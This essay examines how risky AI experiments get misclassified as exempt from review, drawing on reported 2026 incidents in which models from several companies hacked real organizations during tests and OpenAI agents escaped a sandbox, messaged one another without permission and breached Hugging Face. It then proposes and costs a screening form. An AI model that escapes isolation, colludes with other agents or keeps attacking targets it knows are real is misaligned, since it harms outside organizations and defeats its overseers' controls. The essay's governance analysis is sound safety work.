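Dangerous AI work can be classed as ordinary in at least six ways. The researcher may be wrong about how the experiment is set up, or may not know what the model can do. The project may change after it is classified, or it may be a harmless-looking part of something risky. The exempt category may be too vague, or the researcher may have a reason to want the work exempt. In 2026, models from four AI companies broke into real computer systems during tests. The companies were wrong about the tests, and a second person who only read a description of the tests would probably have made the same mistakes.

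### Wrong facts and unknown abilities

Suppose a doctoral student wants to test whether an AI agent (a model that can run commands and use software) can find security flaws in a practice website. She writes on her form that the agent has no internet access, because she read this in the manual for the university's computing cluster. But last month an administrator opened a connection so that another group could install software.

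A researcher might honestly but wrongly report that her AI agent has no internet access. Having the university decide whether her project is exempt wouldn't help much, because the staff's main advantage over researchers is that they know the rules better, and she hasn't misread a rule. They would read "no internet access" and agree that the project is ordinary. Someone who tried to load an outside web page from the agent's machine would discover the mistake in a minute or two.

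A model's capabilities are harder to check. A team might train a model to repair bugs in students' programs and accurately describe the project as a teaching aid. To repair bugs, the model has to find them, and it could turn out to be very good at finding the kind that attackers could use against other people's software. A reviewer with a security background might ask about this risk, but the team could only guess at the answer before training. It would help more to test the model during training and reconsider the project's classification if the results are surprising.

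### Changed and divided projects

A correct classification can become wrong when the project changes. For example, a researcher might test an agent that answers customer emails on a fake mailbox with invented customers. Two months later, she connects it to a real mail server to make the results more realistic, and it can now write to strangers. The official who confirmed the classification can't help unless she tells him about the change. Iowa State makes researchers recertify exempt studies after certain changes, but a rule like this works only if the researcher notices that her change matters.

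The advantage of having the institution decide is clearer when a risky project consists of several ordinary ones. Three students in one lab might each register a project. One collects known software flaws and examples of attacks that use them. Another trains a coding model to keep trying after it fails, and the third builds a system that lets a model work on many computers at once. Each form describes fairly normal research, but together the three projects could produce an automated attacker.

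When a project is split among three students and each certifies only her own part, none of them has a reason to think about the other two parts. A supervisor could also divide the work this way on purpose to avoid review. An official who received all three forms might see the connection if he had time to compare them. He wouldn't have to approve the projects in advance. Researchers could file their forms and begin at once, and he could still search the register for projects with the same supervisor, model or dataset.

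### Vague categories and convenient answers

A university might exempt "evaluation of existing models" from review. One researcher then gives a chatbot 500 multiple-choice questions about network security, while another lets an agent attack a replica of a hospital's network. Both can honestly claim the exemption, because both are evaluating existing models.

An official would probably stop the second project, and after a few such cases he would apply the category consistently. But other researchers couldn't predict his decisions from its wording. Whoever made the decision, the university could solve most of the problem by rewriting the category to exclude agents that can attack other computers.

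The last problem is that the researcher has an interest in the answer. Suppose her conference deadline is in nine days and a review takes three weeks. One question on the form is whether her agent could reach computers outside the test. She thinks it probably couldn't, so she ticks "no", although she would have ticked "not sure" for a colleague's project. A second person without a deadline doesn't have this bias, which is the best reason to have someone else decide. But he needs more than a ticked box, which doesn't show whether she tested the connection or only assumed it was blocked.

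### What the companies believed in 2026

In each of the 2026 cases, a company treated a test as routine when it needed more protection than it had. None of the cases seems to have involved an exemption form, so they aren't wrong exemptions in the strict sense. Most of them happened in tests run with Irregular, an Israeli company that checks models for AI developers before release. The other major case was OpenAI's own test, in which agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

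| | Irregular's tests for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | OpenAI's test before the Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| What the work was believed to be | A hacking exercise against fictional targets, without internet access | A routine measurement of hacking ability, with each agent isolated |
| Who had accepted the set-up | Irregular, and the developers that relied on it | OpenAI, which had tested it and restarted the work after an earlier problem |
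| Which belief was false | The machines were offline | The isolation was strong enough for these models |

None of the companies has named the people who approved the tests. Developers run such tests without many of a model's usual safeguards to measure everything it can do. Isolation is then the main protection for outsiders, who can be left with almost no protection if developers wrongly believe a test is isolated.

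### Four companies and one open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which its Claude models had to retrieve hidden information from a made-up organization's computers. Anthropic told the models that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access. The models did have internet access, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew it. In six runs, the models broke into the systems of three real organizations.

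Anthropic had unintentionally passed its mistake on to the models, which treated most of what they found as part of the exercise. One model continued its attack even after identifying the target as real, while a newer one stopped. Anthropic concedes that a test range with only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk", and an official who read a description of this one would very likely have judged it low-risk too.

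The same problem affected three other developers. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta learned from Irregular that its model had broken into an outside service. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. Irregular attributed all four developers' cases to one issue, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta In Disclosing AI Hacks*.

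If each developer had appointed its own official to confirm that the tests were safe, all four officials would probably have relied on the same assurance from Irregular, so their checks would not have been independent. If someone at any of the companies had tested the connection, they might have found the problem for all of them.

The companies describe the cause differently. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, while Anthropic called it a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. According to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said at an event in London that staff had not set up the isolation as intended, citing human error and time pressure. He also said the fix was "very straightforward" and took less than a day.

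A source quoted by Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, said that Irregular and the AI companies weren't fully aligned on procedures and safeguards. According to the article, these evaluations typically have internet access. If some of Irregular's staff expected a live connection, they could have tested it, found it working and seen nothing wrong. People checking a set-up therefore need a written description of what it should be, agreed by both sides beforehand.

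Anthropic found its cases by searching 141,006 runs, six of which involved a break-in. A spot check of a random 5% of the transcripts would have had about a 74% chance of missing all six. Testing the connections before the runs began would have been much more efficient, and Anthropic lists this among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

Another option was monitoring, which experts cited in Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* thought could have revealed the connection in time to stop the tests. Someone who approves an experiment but doesn't monitor it can't do that, however carefully they read the form.

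### OpenAI's tested sandbox

OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox its agents worked in, an isolated virtual computer (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). The agents still escaped by combining previously unknown flaws in supporting software. A simple connection test would probably have found nothing wrong.

The false belief was partly about what the models could do. OpenAI already had some evidence of their abilities, but it came from work nobody would have thought dangerous. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how, on May 8, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to get around the restrictions and reach the internet. By May 26, other agents had succeeded. A researcher filling in a review form would have described the original task as training a model to fill in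 spreadsheets, and any reviewer would have approved it.

The models were also changing. OpenAI later found that agents probed their surroundings increasingly often during a training run that contributed to the main model in the breach. The training rewarded some of this probing, which may have made the model more likely to probe in the hacking tests. Even an accurate assessment made before that run would have been out of date, although nobody had edited the plan.

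OpenAI was also wrong about some of the tasks. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and some were impossible, which the test's creators hadn't intended. Agents with no legitimate way to finish kept looking for other ways, and 93% of the problems they discussed with one another came from those 198. If a form had asked whether every problem was solvable, the researchers would probably have answered yes. Someone who checked the earlier results could have seen which problems no model had solved.

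OpenAI's choice of what to monitor came closest to being a mistaken exemption, because its monitoring didn't cover these evaluations at the time. The institution had in effect exempted a whole class of work from monitoring, so taking the decision away from individual researchers wouldn't have corrected this.

### When a second person did look

At OpenAI, people outside the experiment examined it while it was running. On June 27 a security alert led on-call staff to a hacking evaluation whose agents were communicating without permission and using an internal service to reach other parts of the network. The staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. About a week later, the agents' activity made the service unavailable. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7. The next day, agents reached the internet again by another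 route.

These reviewers had evidence of what the agents were doing, rather than a mistaken form, but misjudged how much it mattered. Another team had seen unauthorized messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't realize that the agents had built a message board, or how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise describes several signs that the company missed or didn't act on.

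Checking the facts helps only if they reach someone who understands them and can stop the work. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who may halt a run or approve a restart. An institution could have made the same mistake in a formal review, particularly if the reviewer saw one alert at a time and treated each as a technical fault.

### Reading a report and inspecting the work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed a company document in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review was "based solely on" Anthropic's internal report, and the reviewers called it relatively lightweight. A review like this can reveal a weak argument or a missing risk. But if the report had contained a false statement about how Anthropic had isolated a model, the reviewers would have had little chance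 of noticing.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows what closer inspection can add and how much work it takes. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and that 700 of them had joined the attack. The investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

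No university could do this for every experiment, and few experiments would justify it. But many checks take much less effort. The student with the practice website could attach a dated record of her failed attempt to connect to an outside page, so the official would still only read a form, but it would contain evidence.

Outside inspectors also have interests that can affect their reports. METR worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting researchers in after serious incidents, and it admits that this concern affected some judgment calls during drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes an arrangement that would give reviewers more independence. Six METR employees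 get broad access and can publish without Anthropic's prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

### What a second person might still catch

Institutional determination might still have helped in the 2026 cases, because a second person might have asked a question that the test's designers missed. In at least one of Anthropic's tests and one of Google's, the fictional target had the same name as a real organization. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) describes a similar coincidence in OpenAI's tests with Irregular. The designers presumably thought of the name as part of their story. Someone new to the exercise might have searched for the name online, found a real company and asked what would happen if the model did the same.

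An institution can also apply what it learns from one project to others. When Anthropic found the first suspicious transcripts on July 23, it stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. A researcher who certifies her own work might fix her experiment without realizing that another group has the same problem. A central office could warn every affected group if it kept a register of which groups used the same software or outside company. It would not need the power to approve each project to do this.

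The argument about conflicts of interest is strong for the student with the deadline, but weaker inside a company. A reviewer in a company may not care whether one team finishes on time, but still works for an employer that wants to release its model. An outside testing company has a conflict too, because it wants to keep its clients. Lahav's remark about time pressure suggests that haste played a part at Irregular, though it isn't evidence that anyone knowingly gave a false answer. No such evidence has come out in the other cases either, but the companies wrote most of the accounts.

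We also can't tell from these cases which of the six routes is most common. They came to light because models left traces in computer systems, and the companies then searched for more. Dividing a project or reading a vague category generously might never leave such a trace. Even for this kind of incident, the public count may be incomplete. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on August 7 Irregular declined to say whether other clients had been affected. Google's three cases became public six weeks later, although Irregular says it had notified the relevant companies in late July.

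### Whether this matters for universities

Someone could reasonably object that all of this happened at a few rich companies, with some of the most capable models in the world. Most university experiments use smaller models that don't take actions. An astronomer's galaxy classifier can't break into a hospital's computers, even if she is wrong about whether her own computer is online.

The companies' figures partly support this objection. Break-ins were very rare even in Anthropic's hacking tests. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behavior, and OpenAI found that a model could be more than a hundred times less likely to attack its surroundings when run with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. Though preliminary, this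 result suggests that people can test capable agents without this happening regularly.

The Hugging Face breach is probably a poor guide to university research for now, because it required a powerful unreleased model and a very large number of agents. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have similar abilities soon. A researcher who builds an agent from such a model may lack the safeguards of a commercial product.

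The Irregular cases are more relevant. Anthropic says its models used only basic methods, and the underlying mistake was an open connection that people believed was closed. University clusters have many users, administrators change the settings, and a student may have nobody assigned to watch her agent overnight. We don't know how often this leads to harm, because no university seems to have searched its own experiments as Anthropic did. But the danger is mostly limited to projects in which a model can run commands or send messages, and researchers can usually tell whether theirs is one of them.

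## Which exemption procedure would suit machine learning experiments?

Most institutions would probably do best with a short form on which researchers answer questions about checkable facts. Ordinary experiments could then start at once, and the rest would go to a reviewer. Having a reviewer confirm every form as well would take far more work for each extra dangerous experiment caught, and would catch hardly any if the reviewer saw only the researcher's answers. It could still be worthwhile where experiments are few and the worst outcome is very bad. Nobody seems to have tried such a form on machine learning research in general, so any comparison has to use assumed numbers.

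### Who would decide under existing proposals

China has gone furthest. In April 2026 ten government bodies published rules for the ethics review of AI research and development, which Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates in full. The head of a project applies to an ethics committee at her university or company, and the committee decides how closely to review the project. If the risks are no greater than those of daily life, two or more members can review it. Otherwise at least five members meet. The committee normally has 30 days to decide. Government-organized experts then re-examine three listed types of work: systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behavior, emotions or health; systems that can sway public opinion; and highly autonomous decision-making where safety or health is at stake.

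Someone has to decide whether a project needs review before the committee sees it, so the institution may not make the whole determination under these rules, although it appears to. The rules mainly cover work that may pose ethical risks, for example to life, health or public order. A researcher who thinks her image classifier poses none presumably doesn't apply.

The list also reflects the government's worries. *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the draft by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, describes the aim as confirming that AI doesn't endanger lives or undermine the party-led social order. A model that writes malicious software isn't on the list, though a committee would presumably still review it. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that a pilot of the system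 began in selected regions in May.

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, would give the researcher a larger role. They sort new biological data into five levels by how much the data could help an AI model design dangerous viruses. The vast majority of data would be at level 0 and have no restrictions. Level 4 includes measurements of which changes make a potential pandemic virus spread more easily. The researcher would classify her data before collecting them, ideally with a simple tool written by an independent national board. A local or regional committee would check her answer by a guaranteed deadline, and the board would review the riskiest types of experiment.

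Bloomfield and colleagues want rules that leave little room for local judgment, and they criticize US policy for asking scientists what is "reasonably anticipated". Yet their draft levels depend on what data are "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system. They acknowledge that the board would have to replace this phrase with named virus families, data types and quantities. Factual questions about danger are evidently hard to write, even for people who set out to write them.

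Under other proposals, the level of risk determines who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the chip company NVIDIA's policy for its AI products, which has five risk levels. Engineers document their own evaluations at the lowest three, a business unit leader approves level 4, and an independent committee approves level 5. If the engineers also assign the level, a level 5 product that they rate too low will not reach the committee.

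For the largest training runs, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies first notify a regulator, later submit a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually need approval. These runs take so much planning that a review would add relatively little delay.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) sets risk levels for research on models that deceive. High-risk projects must register with an institutional review body, name a responsible lead researcher and get an external review before publication. The high-risk level includes work where deception "may emerge unpredictably", which is hard to report in advance.

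Some proposals divide the work between researchers and committees. *Assessing dual use risks in AI research* (Brenneis, 2025) recommends checklists, early registration of studies, and a role for research ethics committees. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) proposed a committee just for AI research.

*Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)*, by Eto, Miller and colleagues, sorts AI studies on people into three stages, from early exploration through testing to real-world use. The companion tool, which Eto describes in *AI HSR Risk Reference Tool*, is for IRB reviewers and doesn't let researchers exempt their own studies. Eto reports that the tool raised reviewers' confidence by 21%, but this doesn't show that their decisions became more accurate.

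### An illustrative test

Suppose an institution uses a form with six disqualifying questions. It is only an illustration, and nobody has validated it:

1. Can the model, or any code it runs, reach live systems outside the experiment, such as the internet, a mail server or laboratory equipment?
2. Does the project use a model above a stated capability level, according to the institution's current list?
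3. Does the training reward any capability on a list of dangerous ones, such as breaking into computers or evading human oversight?
4. Does the project use biological or chemical data on a list of hazardous data?
5. Does it involve human participants, identifiable private data or a dataset that its creators have withdrawn?
6. Does the team plan to release the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who has them to run or modify it?

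If the researcher answers "no" to every question, she files the form and begins. If she answers "yes" or "not sure" to any of the first five, the project goes to a reviewer before it starts. If she answers "yes" to the last, only the model's release has to wait for review, and she can run the experiment in the meantime.

None of the questions is about whether the researcher means well. Williams-Jones (2026) argues in *When Intent Isn't Enough* that focusing on researchers' intentions misses how harm arises when other people reuse their work. Intentions are also hard to check, because a reviewer can look at a model's name, a dataset or the code that assigns rewards, but not at what the researcher hopes to achieve.

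Researchers should attach evidence to the form where it is easy to produce. For the question about live systems, this could be a dated record of a failed connection attempt. Such a record can't show that the isolation would hold against a very capable model, which is one reason to include a separate question about capability.

The researcher can look up an existing model on the capability list, but a model she trains herself won't be on it. The form could classify her project by the strongest model she starts from, and she could then fill it out again once she has tested the new model.

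Some evidence supports asking about data. Bloomfield and colleagues describe Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Its developers left viruses that infect animals and people out of the training data. Some of the same researchers later trained it further on viruses that infect humans. It became better at predicting the sequences of human viruses it hadn't seen and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Adding a modest amount of data can therefore restore an ability that a developer tried to leave out.

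But a list of named organisms would miss some hazards. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends screening genetic sequences for function and for hazards spread across short fragments, as well as for similarity to known threats. Software could run this screen when the researcher uploads her data, so she wouldn't have to recognize the hazard herself.

Decisions about releasing model weights need their own reviewers because nobody can recall weights once others have copied them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that the lead researcher, an unaffiliated safety reviewer and an outside expert decide together whether to withhold risky results. Three people would be excessive for a small model that identifies birds. One reviewer could clear such cases in minutes and refer the rest to all three.

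### Three experiments

| Question | Image classifier ablation | Chemistry fine-tuning | Agent evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live systems | No | No | Yes |
| Model above the level | No | No | Yes |
| Dangerous training | No | No | No |
| Hazardous data | No | No for solubility, yes for nerve agents | No |
| People or withdrawn data | No | No | No |
| Release of weights | No | Yes | No |
| Result | Start now | Start now and review the release, or review first | Review first |

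The first researcher runs an ablation, removing one part of an image classifier at a time and retraining it to see how much each part contributes. She uses public photographs of birds and can start the same day.

The form would need a more precise description than "public data". *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) found that authors were still using datasets, such as Tiny Images, that their creators had withdrawn. NeurIPS has since given authors and reviewers a list of withdrawn datasets, so a researcher can answer this part of the question by looking up the dataset's name there.

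In the chemistry example, a researcher further trains an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, to predict how well drug-like molecules dissolve. She can start immediately, but a reviewer must look at the model before she publishes it. If her dataset also records how poisonous nerve agents are, she needs a review before training. This applies even if she wants to steer drug companies away from poisons, because the same predictions would help someone find one.

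Exemption is harder to decide for a dataset of two million compounds copied from published papers, because the researcher probably doesn't know everything in it. A program could compare the compounds with a list of hazards, but someone would have to write that list first, because the levels Bloomfield and colleagues propose cover only pathogens.

In the agent evaluation, a team measures how well a powerful model repairs software by running commands and downloading code. The download connection alone is enough to require a reviewer. Even if the team blocked the connection and attached the record, the evaluation would still need a reviewer because of the capability question. A team that used a weak model offline could start immediately.

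Many agent projects would need review under this test. A reviewer could save time by approving a standard set-up once, with fixed download sites and monitoring, and letting later projects use it unchanged. But a flaw in that set-up would affect every project that used it, so the reviewer should inspect it much more closely than any single experiment.

*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) proposes a useful addition for AI agents that do research themselves. A person would have to authorize, on record, any physical experiment or irreversible action that an agent initiates. The project's reviewer can't foresee every such action, so this authorization would have to happen while the agent works.

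### What each procedure would cost

Suppose researchers start 10,000 experiments a year, of which 50 are dangerous. The form flags 500, including 45 of the dangerous ones. A reviewer spends an hour on each file and recognizes every dangerous experiment the form flagged. If reviewers also read the unflagged files, they catch half of the five dangerous ones the form missed. Without a form, researchers refer 300 experiments on their own initiative, including 30 of the dangerous ones.

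| Procedure | Reviewer hours | Dangerous experiments missed |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided self-certification | 300 | 20 |
| Form, with review of flagged projects | 500 | 5 |
| Form, with confirmation of every file | 10,000 | 2.5 on average |

These numbers are invented, but their scale is realistic. NeurIPS alone received 21,575 papers in 2025 (NeurIPS, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025), and one paper can report dozens of experiments, so an institution would have to review projects rather than individual runs. The 5% flagged share is also close to the share of papers that NeurIPS reviewers flagged for ethics review, which was 4.37% in 2022 and 3.77% in 2023 (NeurIPS, 2023). However, those reviewers were looking for a much wider range of problems, and a lab that mostly studies agents would flag far more than 5%.

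Reviewing the flagged projects takes about 11 hours for each dangerous one found. Confirming every file takes 10,000 hours and finds 2.5 more dangerous projects. That is 4,000 hours for each additional one, or 3,800 if we leave out the 500 hours that the flagged files would take anyway. If each of the other 9,500 projects waits a week for confirmation, the delay also comes to 3,800 weeks for each additional one found.

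Researchers also spend time on the forms, averaging less than 15 minutes with the pilot wizard for human subjects research. At 15 minutes each, 10,000 forms would take 2,500 hours, five times as long as reviewing the flagged projects. Shortening the form to five minutes would therefore save more time than abolishing the reviews.

Catching one missed experiment takes 4,000 hours of reviewers' time, which costs $400,000 at $100 an hour. That is too much if the worst a missed experiment could do is crash a department's server. But if each missed experiment has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion of damage, the expected damage is $1 million, so confirmation is worth the reviewers' time, though the delays might still outweigh the benefit. With damage of this size, confirmation is worth the reviewers' time as long as the chance is above one in 2,500.

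A very bad worst case justifies 10,000 hours of review, but reading every file may not be the best use of them. Reviewers could instead spend 20 hours on each flagged project, or inspect the network connections of every project in which a model runs commands. Full confirmation is justified only if it is better than these alternatives as well as better than doing nothing.

### Whether reviewers see more than the form

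The most important assumption is that reviewers catch half the misses. If they read only the same six answers, they will catch almost none, and the 10,000 hours will be wasted. If they inspect the code and the computer set-up, they might catch four of the five misses. But at five hours a file, this would take 50,000 hours, or 12,500 hours for each one caught.

NeurIPS's experience is discouraging for anyone who wants to rely on people's judgment about which papers need ethics review. In 2021 it gave 882 papers to two independent committees. One flagged 23 for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only 3. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of fewer than one paper on average, so the flags were close to random, though not entirely.

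Dedicated reviewers should do better than those committees, which were mainly judging the science. But when Bengio and colleagues assigned two ethics reviewers to each flagged paper, the two disagreed about whether there was any ethical issue in roughly a quarter of cases. The reviewers also found it hard to judge a paper from the authors' checklist answers without reading all of it, so an hour per file may be optimistic.

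Reviewers also raised false alarms. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, had to examine 115 flagged main-track papers by hand because nobody had specified the problem. They found no apparent issue in 103, about a quarter of all main-track papers flagged that year. Reviewers were inconsistent in both years, and the organizers found papers they had overlooked by running a simple automatic search for terms such as "facial recognition".

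Ethical problems in finished papers differ from dangers in planned experiments, so these figures don't show how many of the five misses a safety reviewer would catch. Institutions could find out by secretly adding invented projects to the reviewers' workload. If reviewers approved 15 out of 20 dangerous projects whose forms contained mistakes, the institution would know that confirmation added little protection.

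Judging whether an experiment is exempt may become harder as AI writes more of the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human review comments have become much less frequent in open-source AI projects, and argues that approval is meaningful only if the approver understands the system. By that standard, a reviewer's approval would mean little if they had only an hour to read a training program that even its owner hadn't fully read.

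### What spot checks can and can't find

Instead of confirming files beforehand, an institution could check some of them later. If *N* files contain *k* errors and staff check *n* files at random, each error has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of escaping the sample. The chance of finding at least one is therefore about:

1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*

Suppose there are 10,000 self-certified files. If 100 contain errors, staff have a 95% chance of finding at least one by checking about 295 files. If only 5 contain errors, staff have to check about 4,500 files for the same chance, and on average they will find about two of the five.

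The formula assumes that staff recognize every error they see. If they recognize half, they need to check about 590 files in the first case and 9,000 in the second.

Random checks are therefore good for measuring common mistakes. If staff check 295 of 10,000 files at random and find no errors, the institution can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of its files contain errors. But the check would provide almost no evidence about whether the other 9,705 files include five very dangerous projects.

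To find the dangerous projects, staff should choose files that are more likely to be wrong. They could look for projects that used more computing power than the plan implied, forms on which the researcher changed a "yes" to a "no", or several projects in one lab that share a model. Suppose this search selects 300 files, including four of the five dangerous ones. At an hour per file, staff who recognize all four would spend 75 hours for each one found. A random sample of 300 would contain an average of 0.15 dangerous projects.

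The figure of four out of five is a guess. Targeted checks find only the problems that someone thought to look for, and researchers may learn what attracts attention and avoid it, so it makes sense to keep some random checks. It also makes sense to do the most urgent checks early. For example, software can test whether an agent's computer is offline at the start of each run.

### False answers and honest mistakes

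If staff check 295 of 10,000 files at random, a researcher who lies on the form has about a 3% chance of being checked. If the lie saves her a three-week wait and she cares only about her own convenience, deterring her would take a penalty about 34 times as bad as the wait, equivalent to nearly two years of delay. If the review took two days, a penalty equivalent to about ten weeks of delay would be enough. Most researchers are more honest than this, but fast reviews probably do more to encourage accurate answers than severe penalties do.

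A researcher who knowingly gives a false answer should still be guilty of research misconduct and lose her right to self-certify. The same should apply if she claims to have tested a connection but didn't, even if she sincerely believed it was closed. If she ran the test, attached the result and was wrong for a reason she couldn't have known, she should face no penalty, provided she stops the experiment and reports the problem as soon as she discovers it. Penalizing her would give her a reason to hide it. The institution would still have a duty to warn or compensate anyone the experiment harmed.

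China's rules are less precise about this. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* notes that they contain no penalties of their own and that violations fall under existing laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data. The rules also have no separate provision for honest mistakes.

Researchers also need a remedy for the institution's errors. Under the Chinese rules, a researcher has three working days to appeal, and the same committee decides again within seven. Bloomfield and colleagues propose sending appeals to an independent body. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a compromise for publication disputes that needs fewer resources, a new committee on which at least half the members took no part in the original decision.

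### Who should update the questions

Rules about new technology often use something easy to measure in place of the danger itself. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper on legal rules for emerging technologies, describes how careless drafting or technical change can make such a substitute stop working. The capability list could easily fail this way. If staff last updated it in January, a researcher who uses a stronger model from March can truthfully answer that her model isn't on it. The form should treat any model that nobody has assessed as "not sure".

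The list can also become too strict. As ordinary models improve, more of them will exceed a fixed level, and reviewers will face a growing queue. The institution should raise the level only if it has evidence that the models below the new level are safe enough, for example from tests or from a year of reviews that found nothing wrong. It shouldn't raise the level just so that the form flags only 5% of projects again, because a model is no less likely to damage someone's computer when models like it are common.

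Bloomfield and colleagues propose that their national board regularly review its rules. In China, two ministries and other departments maintain the list of work that needs expert re-examination and can change it as needed. With a shared list, similar projects get the same treatment and universities don't each have to test models themselves, but an error in the list would affect everyone.

A sensible division would be for an outside body to maintain the lists of capable models and hazardous data, while each institution's technical staff write the questions about its own networks. Teams that want to run the experiments can suggest changes but shouldn't approve them. Staff should keep a dated version of the form with each set of answers. If the list gains a chemical in June, they can find every project that declared chemistry data under the old version and ask its researcher to answer again.

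### The best case for confirming everything

Full institutional determination makes the most sense where dangerous projects are common. Suppose a security lab runs only 200 projects a year, but 50 of them are dangerous and the form again misses 5. Confirming every file takes 200 hours, so if reviewers catch half the misses, they spend 80 hours per catch instead of 4,000. If the lab's researchers also have to reserve computers weeks ahead, a short review need not delay their experiments.

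With four projects a week, the reviewer at such a lab can also inspect the systems, talk to the researchers and remember that another team is building a related tool, and he has no paper deadline of his own. If the worst outcome is irreversible, it is better to find the form's faults before an experiment, so even a lab that plans to rely on the form might confirm every answer for the first year.

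*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that a system that summarizes papers shouldn't face the same controls as one that can order materials and run chemical or biological experiments. For advanced systems, it recommends a documented safety case, independent evaluation and the ability to suspend the system immediately. An institution could require confirmation of an exemption for research with these systems without requiring it from everyone who uses a language model.

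### The best case for leaving it to researchers

The case for unaided self-certification is strongest in fields where almost no projects are dangerous. If astronomers run 1,000 projects a year to classify galaxies, filling out a 15-minute form for each would take them 250 hours and might never reveal a dangerous project. They also understand their experiments better than an administrator would.

A form can make people less careful. A researcher who has truthfully answered "no" to six questions may feel that she has dealt with safety, even if the form omits the real danger. Without a form, she has to think about what could go wrong. Anyone can also download an open-weight model and experiment at home without asking permission, so the burden of review falls mainly on people who are willing to follow rules.

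These arguments are good reasons to keep the form short, but they don't justify dropping it everywhere. In the illustrative comparison, unaided researchers miss 20 dangerous projects, and the form prevents 15 of those misses. It takes an additional 200 hours from reviewers and 2,500 from researchers, or 180 hours for each miss prevented. If unaided researchers missed only 6 dangerous projects, the form would take about 2,700 hours to prevent one miss. Nobody knows which figure is closer for machine learning. For human subjects research, HHS expects that letting researchers decide "without additional protections" would probably lead to inaccurate determinations.

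The astronomers could have an even shorter form, with one question about whether the project involves a model that runs commands, a model above the capability level, listed data, people or a planned release. Those who answer "no" would finish in about a minute, so 1,000 of them would spend about 17 hours a year on it in total.
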